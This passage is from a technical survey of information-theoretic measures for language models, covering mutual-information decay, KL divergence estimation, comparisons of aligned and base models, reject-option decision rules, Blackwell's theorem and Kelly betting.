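The values come from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence built from similarities between data points, and are not mutual information in bits, despite the paper's title. The reasoning models' mean values range from 0.06 to 4.04, so comparisons between models mean little. A better estimator would not solve a second problem. Each question has one listed answer, so the question already determines the answer. If different questions produce different states, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, every state from the first step onwards holds all the Shannon information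 about the answer, and the mutual information cannot rise. Usable information may rise, because each written step does some of the computation that a limited reader of the states could not do.

Qian and colleagues also give two theorems that link higher mutual information to a lower error rate. The theorem that sets an upper bound on the error applies only to the best possible guess from the model's internal states. The model's own answers can be wrong more often, because it may not use the information in those states.

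The paper's interventions are more informative than its theorems. Preventing the models from generating the peak tokens clearly reduced accuracy, while blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect. This shows that words like "Wait" matter to the reasoning, perhaps because they lead the model to check its work, but it does not isolate the information in the states at those points. A second intervention, which passed the states at the peaks through part of the model a second time, comes closer to isolating it. This raised the accuracy of a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 20% in relative terms.

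## Measuring what a model predicts and how two models differ

A language model's predictions are easier to examine than its internal states because the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Researchers usually lack the right distribution to compare these predictions with, since nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text. Some therefore look for flaws that can be detected without those probabilities. Others train models on artificial text from a source they built, or compare a model with an altered version of itself.

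### The unknown entropy of text

Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, asked how to tell whether a network could still improve. They were writing about the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward, which was a standard choice before transformers. An LSTM could predict Wikipedia text with a cross-entropy of about 1.4 bits per character, while the best custom compression software reached about 1.3.

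The entropy of the text is the same for both, so the software's KL was about 0.1 bits per character lower, but we don't know how much KL remained. If the entropy of Wikipedia were 1.2 bits per character, the remaining KLs would be 0.2 and 0.1 bits, and the software would have halved the avoidable loss. If the entropy were 0.8 bits, they would be 0.6 and 0.5, and both systems would be far from optimal. Every model's cross-entropy is an upper limit on the entropy, and better models lower that limit, but the loss alone gives no lower limit.

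### Mutual information against distance

Lin and Tegmark proposed a test that doesn't need the entropy. It counts how often each pair of characters occurs $d$ positions apart, then uses those counts to compute the mutual information between the two characters. Repeating this for many values of $d$ gives a curve. A model that had learned the true distribution would generate text with the same curve as real text, so a gap between the curves shows that the model's KL is above zero.

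They also tested Markov models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Suppose each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s copies the previous symbol 90% of the time. As in the earlier cue example, neighbours share 0.531 bits and symbols two positions apart share 0.320. At a distance of 10 the mutual information is 0.008 bits, and at 20 it is 0.0001. Lin and Tegmark prove that this exponential decay is general. If a Markov process can reach every state from every other and has no fixed cycle, then at long distances

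$$I(d) \approx C\,|\lambda_2|^{2d}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities (0.8 in the example). The same holds for hidden Markov models, whose visible symbols depend on an unseen Markov process.

In 100 MB of Wikipedia, the mutual information fell with distance roughly as a power law, $I(d) \propto d^{-k}$. Each doubling of the distance then divides the mutual information by the same factor, so some dependence survives over long stretches of text. Lin and Tegmark trained a three-layer LSTM on this sample and had it generate 1 MB of text. The mutual information in the generated text also followed a rough power law with a similar slope. It matched Wikipedia's at short distances but fell well below it at long ones, so the LSTM was missing long-range dependencies. A Markov model on pairs of characters had about a thousand times as many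 parameters as the LSTM, yet at distances of about five characters or more it captured less than a fifth as much mutual information.

Counting error is unlikely to explain the LSTM's shortfall. Raw counts overstate mutual information when data are scarce. With the 206 distinct symbols in the Wikipedia sample, the excess could reach roughly 0.03 bits for 1 MB of text, compared with 0.0003 bits for 100 MB. That error would have raised the LSTM's curve, yet the curve was still lower. A matching curve would have been much weaker evidence about the model's quality, because a model can reproduce the statistics of every pair of symbols and still write nonsense.

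Lin and Tegmark explained the power law by hierarchy. In their toy grammar, each symbol expands into $q$ new symbols, each of those expands again, and so on. Two symbols $d$ positions apart in the finished string have their nearest common ancestor about $\log_q d$ generations back, so the path between them through the tree has about $2\log_q d$ steps. If mutual information decays exponentially along that path, it falls as

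$$q^{-\gamma \cdot 2\log_q d} = d^{-2\gamma}$$

which is a power law in $d$.

Both the observation and the explanation have drawn criticism. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found exponential decay over about 10 characters followed by a near plateau, and warned that the slow decline there could be mistaken for a power law. Lin and Tegmark themselves noted that the long-range information in their Wikipedia sample seemed to come mostly from HTML-like markup.

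*Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measured the mutual information between part-of-speech tags instead of characters. A power law fitted its decay with distance in the text better than an exponential did (reduced chi-squared of 0.26 against 0.98). But a value near 1 is usually taken to mean that the misfit is about as large as the measurement error, so the exponential isn't ruled out. The paper then measured distance through the syntax tree, where the hierarchical explanation requires exponential decay. A power law fitted better there too (0.11 against 1.3). Even if the power law for distance in the text is real, syntax trees don't seem to produce it in the way Lin and Tegmark proposed.

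Later studies ran the test on transformers. In *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models* (2019), mutual information in text from three- and five-layer transformers had a slowly decaying power-law tail up to a distance of about 500. Its exponent didn't match the training data well, possibly because of the dataset's quality, according to the paper. Both the 117-million- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of GPT-2 kept a power-law decay at long range.

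*Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* (2021) also reports power laws for transformers, but it reports exponential decay for LSTMs, which conflicts with Lin and Tegmark's curve. Both results could be right, because a sum of exponentials with different rates can look like a power law over a limited range, and the layers of an LSTM can lose information at different rates.

Measuring the mutual information between single symbols misses much of the long-range dependence in text, because two characters a page apart provide little information about each other even when their paragraphs share a topic. *L²M* (2025) instead measures the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text, using large language models to approximate the probabilities. This information grows as a power of the block length. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports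 exponents of roughly 0.57 to 0.76 for sequences of up to a few thousand characters, so doubling the length of both blocks multiplies the information they share by about 1.5 to 1.7. The later paper objects that such totals don't show how the dependencies are arranged over different length scales.

The unknown entropy causes trouble here as well. One can estimate the information between blocks by subtracting the model's cross-entropy on the second block with the first in view from its cross-entropy without it. Each cross-entropy includes a KL term, so the result is

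$$\hat I = I + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{without}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{with}}$$

where each KL is the model's average error in that condition. A model that uses long contexts poorly has a larger error with the first block in view, which pushes the estimate down. The growth rate then partly reflects the model.

### Sources that researchers know exactly

These difficulties disappear when researchers build the source of the text themselves. One such source is a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states and writes a symbol with each move, with known probabilities for every move and for stopping. The KL divergence from the automaton to a trained model then has no unknown part. It also splits exactly into next-symbol terms:

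$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{y} \vec P(y)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\vec P(\cdot \mid y) \parallel \vec Q(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

Here $y$ ranges over all string prefixes, $\vec P(y)$ is the probability that a string from $P$ starts with $y$, and $\vec P(\cdot \mid y)$ is the distribution of the next symbol after $y$. If each prefix leads to a single state, grouping the terms by state shows which parts of the automaton the model has learned badly.

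*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposition of this kind to study how much data a model needs to learn a task. Its first automaton has one branch that generates only strings of *a*'s and another that generates strings that start with *b* and contain an odd number of *b*'s. The second branch is a version of the parity problem, which theory suggests is hard for transformers.

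Varying how often the automaton takes each branch changes the number of parity examples, but it also changes the typical length of the strings and the overall distribution that the model has to learn. Suppose we train a model on each resulting corpus and plot the KL for the parity states against the number of parity examples. If the model does badly with few parity examples, any of these changes could be responsible, or parity could just be hard.

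Snæbjarnarson and colleagues controlled the sampling to separate a transition's count from other factors. They replaced each transition probability with a list whose entries track how many times a path has used the transition of interest. Combining these lists along all paths gives the probability of every possible count. A sampler can then draw a corpus with exactly the required number of occurrences, whatever the automaton's probabilities.

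The controlled and uncontrolled curves differed in all three of the paper's settings. In one, which used many randomly drawn automata with dozens of states, the trend in the uncontrolled data reversed. Automata that rarely produce some event differ in structure from those that produce it often, so grouping corpora by count also groups them by automaton. Studies of natural text that relate a skill to its frequency in the training data have the same confounding and can't easily correct for it. On parity, the transformer's KL levelled off as examples accumulated, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

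An exact source can also test how a model updates on evidence in its prompt. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) wrote a tiny programming language with five instructions that act on a tape of bits. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. Given some inputs and outputs, the reference predictor discards every program that contradicts them and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. If the remaining programs gave two answers, with total weights of 1/8 and 1/32, the reference would assign those answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

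For tasks drawn at random from this weighted set, no predictor can have a lower expected loss than the reference, so the entropy floor is known. On a smaller version of the language, the floor fell from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits with eight. A predictor that ignored the inputs and used only the frequency of each output still had a loss 2.2 bits higher than the reference after twelve examples.

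Ozelim and Zenil scored language models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each of two distributions to their midpoint:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The midpoint gives positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under either distribution, so JS is always finite, and it never exceeds 1 bit. Finiteness matters here because the reference gives exactly zero probability to every answer the examples rule out.

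Across 105 configurations, models with 0.8 to 675 billion parameters and frontier systems answered up to 92% of queries correctly. Of the 46 configurations that exposed their probabilities, 45 were farther from the reference than a random typist, who picks 0, 1 or "end" with equal probability at each step. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the reference. As examples accumulated, models also lost one task they had already solved for every two they gained, compared with one for every nine for the reference.

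A large divergence from this reference isn't necessarily a reasoning error. The prompt tells the model that one fixed program produced the examples, but not which language the program is in or how to weight programs. A model with different expectations about programs would score badly even if it updated those expectations perfectly on the examples. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and say the missing control is to describe the generator in the prompt. The test tasks were also curated, so the reference is no longer guaranteed to be the best predictor for them.

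They partly address the problem with a bound that holds for any choice of weights. A Bayesian predictor that initially gives the true program a weight $w$ can lose at most $-\log_2 w$ bits in total, however long the output is. On 86.7% of 23,998 output sequences, the models lost more than 10 bits, so a Bayesian with the same losses must have started with a weight below 1/1024 on the true program. But the typist would also lose more than 10 bits (14.3 over nine steps). And when there are millions of programs, a prior can reasonably give each one less than a thousandth of the weight. The accuracy results show that the models infer something from the examples, while the divergence shows mainly that their probabilities don't follow this particular prior.

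### The same model before and after training

A comparison between two models needs no true distribution at all, because researchers can compute both sets of probabilities. The usual pair is a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model, which has had further training to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response the two differ. They took 330 requests that a model ought to refuse, each with a fixed answer that complies. At each position in the answer, they gave both models the same request and the same preceding tokens and computed

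$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to position $k$. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training changes mainly how a response begins.

Other results in the paper fit this interpretation. On the same requests, the aligned Llama model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Starting the base model's response with a refusal phrase reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A base model can evidently continue a refusal, so training may need to change little beyond the opening.

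The meaning of such a profile depends on the text used to compute it. The formula that splits KL by prefix weights each prefix by how often the first model produces it. Qi and colleagues used answers that the aligned model would almost never write, so their per-token values don't add up to the KL between the two models' responses. Their profile shows how the aligned model behaves once a compliant answer is under way, which is relevant to how far into a response the training's effect extends.

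In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on a single model, Qwen3-0.6B, with and without a safety prompt. They had the unprompted model respond to 500 harmful requests and computed a symmetric KL, which combines both directions, at each token. The KL peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about the 30th. Openers such as "Sure" and "Here" and formatting marks such as a title had a higher KL than is typical for their position, so the early peak comes partly from particular words that commit the model to an answer.

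Training can also produce a less concentrated profile. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models to assess a request for harm in their written reasoning before answering. They averaged the KL from the aligned to the base model at each position and report that it stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general tasks. They take this as evidence of deeper alignment. It is evidence that the change extends further into the response, but KL doesn't distinguish better safety judgement from a new format. Their training teaches a fixed sequence of assessing, justifying and refusing, which would keep the divergence high by itself. The average at each position also includes only responses long enough to reach it, so the later averages cover a different set of requests than the earlier ones.

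### The same model in another context

The reference distribution can also come from the same model with part of its input removed. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to test whether irrelevant context changes a model's choice of pronoun. Each of the paper's 360 templates mentions two people and contains a blank, as in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The blank clearly refers to the mechanic, whose gender is not stated. The model had to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and the researchers reversed the order of the options in half the runs.

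They compared the template alone with four versions that had a sentence in front. In two of these, the extra sentence used "her" or "his" for the other person, here the customer. In the other two it was unrelated and had no pronouns, to show how much any added text would matter. With only two possible responses, the distribution is a single probability (a Bernoulli distribution). If the model chooses the feminine pronoun with probability $p$ in context and $q$ without it, the divergence in bits is

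$$\mathrm{KL} = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A shift from 50% to 80% gives a KL of 0.278 bits. Kumar and colleagues estimated both probabilities by counting responses over repeated runs, then averaged the KL over templates. If a response never appears in the runs without context, the template's KL can be infinite, so the average depends on how one treats such cases.

Adding context that contained a pronoun substantially shifted the responses of all five models. The size of the shift doesn't show what caused it, so the researchers also estimated the mutual information between the chosen pronoun and five features of the prompt. With the extra sentence, the most informative feature was the gender of the pronoun for the other person, even though that gender is irrelevant to the blank. Cultural stereotypes about the role, which had predicted the choice without context, mattered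 much less or not at all.

Repetition of the nearby pronoun could explain some of this. Kumar and colleagues used a method called Contextuality-by-Default to test whether responses still depend on the context after allowing for every effect it has on each response separately. They did in 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. A bias score measured on isolated sentences may therefore not hold for the same sentences in a conversation. The study used open models and ran all but one at reduced numerical precision, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems.

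### Estimating KL over whole strings

The sum in the definition of KL is easy to compute for a choice between two pronouns, which has two outcomes, or for a next token, which has perhaps 100,000. A whole response can be any of infinitely many strings, so the sum cannot be computed term by term. The usual solution is Monte Carlo estimation. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) analyses this method and proposes an improvement.

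The plain version draws $M$ strings from $P$ and averages their log-ratios:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{P(y^{(m)})}{Q(y^{(m)})}$$

The estimate is unbiased (correct on average), but it can be very noisy. In the earlier passage example, with $P$ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and $Q$ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for answers A, B and C, the KL was 0.861 nats. A single sample gives 1.386 if it is A, −1.792 if it is B and −0.693 if it is C. One sample in five therefore gives a negative estimate, even though KL can't be negative. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 1.08 nats, larger than the KL itself, and averaging $n$ samples reduces it only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

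A common fix adds $Q(y)/P(y) - 1$ to each log-ratio, which ensures that the sum is never negative. The estimate stays unbiased when $Q$ gives no probability to strings that $P$ rules out, because the added term then averages to zero. In the example, the three possible values become 0.636, 3.208 and 0.307, and the standard deviation falls to 0.79. But the added term is very large for any string that is rare under $P$ and common under $Q$. Fine-tuning creates such strings because it is meant to make some of the old model's responses rare.

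Amini and colleagues use a statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever someone can compute that average. They still sample a string from $P$. At each position, the plain method uses only the two probabilities of the token that came up. But both models have already computed probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so the new method uses them all and calculates the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. It then adds these values along the string, including the position of the end symbol, and averages over strings:

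$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\vec P(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<n}) \parallel \vec Q(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<n})\big)$$

For a given prefix, the exact KL is the average of the log-ratio over all possible next tokens, so the estimate remains unbiased. The estimate can't be negative, because every term is a KL divergence. For the one-token answer above, it is always 0.861. For longer strings, it varies only with the sampled prefixes. The extra computation is small compared with running the models.

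Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the Rao–Blackwellized estimator's variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. This is true at each position alone, but it can fail for the sum over positions. Suppose $P$ writes "ax" or "by" with probability 1/2 each, while $Q$ gives each of them 1/4 and gives "bz" 1/2. The log-ratio is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for both of $P$'s strings, so the plain estimate is exact from a single sample. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.144 for "ax" and 1.242 for "by". Its average is correct, but its variance is higher because in the plain estimate the differences between the two strings at the first and second positions cancel. How much the method helps is therefore partly an empirical question.

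In the paper's experiment it helped clearly. The researchers took a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews and trained it further to write positive ones, then estimated the KL from the new model to the old. They used 512 prompts and generated 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation for different numbers of samples per prompt:

| Estimator | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
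|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| With the added term | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| With the added term, optimally scaled | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

A drop in standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the plain method would need about twice as many samples for the same precision. The common fix was the worst of the four methods, and its values were also too low on average, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability when the ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$ becomes very large.

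The standard deviations in the table look small because they are for averages over all the prompts. If the errors for different prompts are independent, a standard deviation of 0.16 corresponds to about 3.6 for a single response, which is more than half of the KL. Plain Monte Carlo can measure how far a model has moved over a large set of prompts, but a single response gives little information about how far it has moved on one of them. The noise also matters when KL is used as a penalty during training, because each update uses a limited number of samples.

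## Why a measurement is not yet a decision rule

The measures in the last two sections mostly describe models through averages, but a filter must act on each case, for example by keeping a passage or withholding an answer. To do this, it needs five things that a diagnostic does not: a value for the single case, a reference distribution available when the decision is made, a sign as well as a size, a threshold, and a penalty for each kind of error.

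### What a filter needs

Mutual information and V-information are averages over a dataset, so a filter has to use their pointwise versions instead. KL has a value for a single prompt, but estimating it for whole responses requires sampling, and a single sampled response gives only a rough value.

Many of the reference distributions in the earlier studies were available only because the researchers had set them up. Ozelim and Zenil could compute the ideal prediction because they had written the programming language that generated the data, and PVI needs the correct label. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer has neither the ideal prediction nor the correct label. When a model is answering a user, the available references are usually the same model with part of the prompt removed, an earlier version of it, or another model.

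KL measures how far a distribution has moved but not whether the move was an improvement. In the earlier example, a passage moved the model from answer B to answer A, with a KL of 0.861 nats. The KL is the same whichever answer is correct. The passage has helped if A is correct, but if B is correct, it has turned a right answer into a wrong one and lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.792 nats. A filter that kept passages with a high KL would keep misleading passages along with helpful ones, which is why Kim's rule uses the change in the correct answer's log-probability instead.

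The threshold can't come from the measure alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions in three datasets started to go wrong at about 0.5 bits of PVI. This is a useful description of those datasets, but whether to discard every training example below 0.5 bits depends on how much harm a mislabelled example does if it stays, and how much the dataset loses if a good but difficult example is removed. Both depend on how the data will be used.

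### The reject-option rule

Once the costs are known, the best threshold follows from them. Chow, who worked on automatic character recognition, described the optimal rule and its trade-offs in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong answer earns $-t$ and abstaining earns 0, for some $t$ between 0 and 1. If the best available answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score for giving it is

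$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

The rule is therefore to answer when $p$ exceeds $t$ and abstain when $p$ is lower. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the same rule in terms of errors, where a case is rejected when the probability of error is above $1-t$.

These payoffs are less special than they look. Dividing them all by $1-t$ changes no decision and gives 1 for a right answer and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. If a wrong answer costs $L$ times what a right answer earns, the threshold is therefore

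$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Equal stakes give a threshold of 0.5, and a cost of 9 gives 0.9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes adding this rule to the instructions of language model tests: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, because you lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. (The paper gives the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". This is equivalent to setting $t = 0$, so a model that is 1% sure of an answer should still give it. With the same probabilities, the model should guess on these tests but abstain where mistakes have serious consequences.

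As the threshold $t$ rises, each additional withheld answer removes fewer errors on average. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the error probability at which the rule starts to reject, which is $1-t$ here. Withholding another hundred answers therefore removes about forty errors near $t = 0.6$ but only about ten near $t = 0.9$, where the other ninety answers would have been right.

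In some applications nobody can quantify the loss from abstaining. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) study two objectives that don't require this number. One fixes the acceptable error rate among the answers given and maximises the share of questions answered. The other fixes the share of questions that must be answered and minimises the error rate. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on each case's risk of error, with a random choice for cases exactly on the threshold.

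The threshold can be higher than the target error rate. Suppose a third of questions have a 5% risk of error, a third 20% and a third 40%, and the target is 10%. The best rule answers the whole 5% group and a random half of the 20% group. Half of all questions then get an answer, and 10% of those answers are wrong. The rule can accept some questions with twice the target risk because the safer ones lower the average. A user who asks one of the riskier questions faces a higher risk of error than the target suggests.

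### What the score has to get right

The rule doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that $p$ is above 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Franc and colleagues show that a score need only rank cases in order of their true risk of error. One can then find the threshold from examples with known answers, as long as nothing is being optimised against the score in the meantime.

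A filter could use KL or entropy as its score if that measure ordered cases by risk. Entropy doesn't always do so, even when the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the entropy is 0.693 nats and its best answer is right half the time. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is higher, at 0.950 nats, but the best answer is right 60% of the time. A filter that rejects high entropy would reject the safer of these two answers first.

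KL has a similar problem. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) rewrites Chow's rule for classifiers that pay their surprisal as a loss. On a case where the true label distribution is $P$ and the classifier predicts $Q$, the expected loss is $H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$. If abstaining costs $c$, the classifier should abstain when

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) > c - H(P)$$

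The threshold on KL depends on $H(P)$, so it changes from case to case. If $c$ is 1 nat, a KL of 0.5 is acceptable on an easy case with an entropy of 0.1 but too high on an ambiguous case with an entropy of 0.9, so no fixed KL threshold gives the right decision on both. Applying the rule also requires the true distribution, which is unavailable in practice.

If the threshold comes from a user's stated costs rather than from labelled examples, the score has to be a calibrated probability, meaning that answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Another approach is to train for calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary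 Rewards*, had models state a confidence $q$ after reasoning, and rewarded them for correctness and for a good Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. A reward for correctness alone has no such term, so it leaves the model free to guess with full confidence.

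A calibrated model may still not act on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests this by fitting the probability of abstaining as a logistic function of the threshold in the instructions, the model's own confidence, and the difficulty of the question. From the fit it derives the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If the model followed the instructions exactly, this threshold would equal its confidence, and so rise by one percentage point for each extra point of confidence. A constant gap between the two would mean that the model leans towards answering or abstaining whatever its confidence.

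### More information, less use

Even an exact value of mutual information can rank two cues in the wrong order. Suppose a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two cues about it. The noisy cue is the one from the first section, which is wrong 10% of the time and carries 0.531 bits. The partial cue reveals the variable's value 60% of the time and is otherwise blank. Revealing the value removes the full bit of uncertainty, so this cue carries 0.6 bits.

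If an answer is compulsory, the noisy cue allows 90% accuracy. The partial cue allows only 80%, because half of the guesses on blank cues are wrong. If abstaining is allowed, the comparison depends on the price of an error. In the table, a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0:

| | Noisy cue | Partial cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.531 | 0.600 |
| Accuracy if an answer is compulsory | 90% | 80% |
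| Value per question if an error costs 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value per question if an error costs 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value per question if an error costs 10 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the penalty for an error is 10, answering on the noisy cue has an expected score of $0.9 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$, so the best policy is never to answer and the cue is worthless. The partial cue keeps its value because someone who has it can choose to answer only when certain. The noisy cue is better when the penalty is below 3, and the partial cue is better when it is above 3. Ranking the cues by mutual information gives the same order whatever the penalty.

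Hellman and Raviv do prove that the best achievable error rate is at most half of the remaining uncertainty in bits. This limit is 20% for the partial cue, which equals its actual error rate, and 23.5% for the noisy cue, more than double its actual 10%. A signal that leaves very little uncertainty must therefore allow accurate answers, but at ordinary levels of uncertainty the bound is too loose for choosing between signals.

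The value of a signal, as Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines it, is the improvement in the best expected payoff. With $a$ for the action, $\theta$ for the true state and $s$ for the signal, that is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta) \mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

A signal has zero value if it changes beliefs but never the best action. One of Liang's exercises concerns a cue that is right 75% of the time and a second, independent cue of the same quality. The probability of being right rises to 90% when the two agree and drops to 50% when they disagree. Adding the second cue raises the mutual information from 0.189 to 0.332 bits, but accuracy stays at 75% because overruling the first cue never improves the odds. The second cue becomes valuable if abstaining is an option and answering requires, for example, a probability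 of at least 80%, because only two agreeing cues reach that threshold.

### Blackwell's theorem

Some signals are better than others for every purpose. Suppose a partial cue reveals the truth 80% of the time and is blank otherwise. Its holder could flip a coin whenever it is blank and get a noisy cue that is wrong exactly 10% of the time. The partial cue is therefore good for anything the noisy cue is good for. Economists and statisticians call the noisy cue a garbling of the partial cue, because adding random noise to the partial cue reproduces it.

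Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem only if the other is a garbling of it. Otherwise, the other signal does better for some set of payoffs. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, and Liang both stress that this gives only a partial order. For example, neither the 60% partial cue nor the noisy cue ranks above the other. The noisy cue isn't a garbling of the partial cue, because flipping a coin on blanks would give 20% errors instead of 10%. The partial cue isn't a garbling of the noisy cue either, because it sometimes gives certainty, which no processing of the noisy cue can produce. A single number such as mutual information ranks every pair, so its ranking can't always match usefulness.

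By the data processing inequality, a garbling always carries less mutual information than the original, or the same amount. The converse fails, and Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example that they themselves call paradoxical. A state $S$ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. An agent sees one of two signals and picks one of two actions. Action 0 earns 1 if the state is 1, action 1 earns 1 if the state is 2, and nothing earns anything if the state is 0. Each signal takes its two values equally often, with these consequences:

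| Signal | Probability of state 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_2 = 0$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

$X_2$ carries more information about the state than $X_1$ (0.66 bits compared with 0.31), but the average payoff is lower with $X_2$ (3/8 compared with 1/2). Much of the information in $X_2$ is about whether the state is 0, and in that state the choice of action makes no difference.

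One can produce a signal with the statistics of $X_1$ by merging states 0 and 1, so that only "2" or "not 2" remains, and then generating a reading of $X_2$ from the merged state. Rauh and colleagues prove that merging states in this way can never raise the mutual information, whatever the probabilities of the states, but in this example it raises the payoff. Similarly, with text, a passage that changes a single digit in a model's answer may matter more than one that changes much of the wording, yet produce a smaller KL.

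Equal information doesn't imply equal value either. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) works through another example from Rauh and colleagues, which can be read as a choice between two error detectors. The first misses 10% of wrong answers but never flags a right one. The second catches every wrong answer but flags 10% of right ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common, both detectors provide 0.758 bits of information about whether an answer is right. If catching a wrong answer is worth 2 and passing a right one is worth 1, the first has an average value of 1.40 per answer and the second 1.45. If those two values are swapped, the first detector is better.

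### When bits are the right currency

Engineers mistook information for value long before language models existed. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) noted that some had designed radar detectors to transmit as much information as possible, and said that without further analysis this was "unjustified". He wrote that a cost function would generally depend on things outside the communication system. He then looked for a situation in which the information rate is what matters, and found one in gambling.

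Kelly's gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bets are still open. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money, but the wire is wrong 10% of the time. Betting everything on each game maximises the expected capital, and it also leads to certain ruin if the gambler goes on for long enough. Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of the capital each time instead. The long-run growth rate, in doublings per game, is

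$$G = 0.9\log_2(1+f) + 0.1\log_2(1-f)$$

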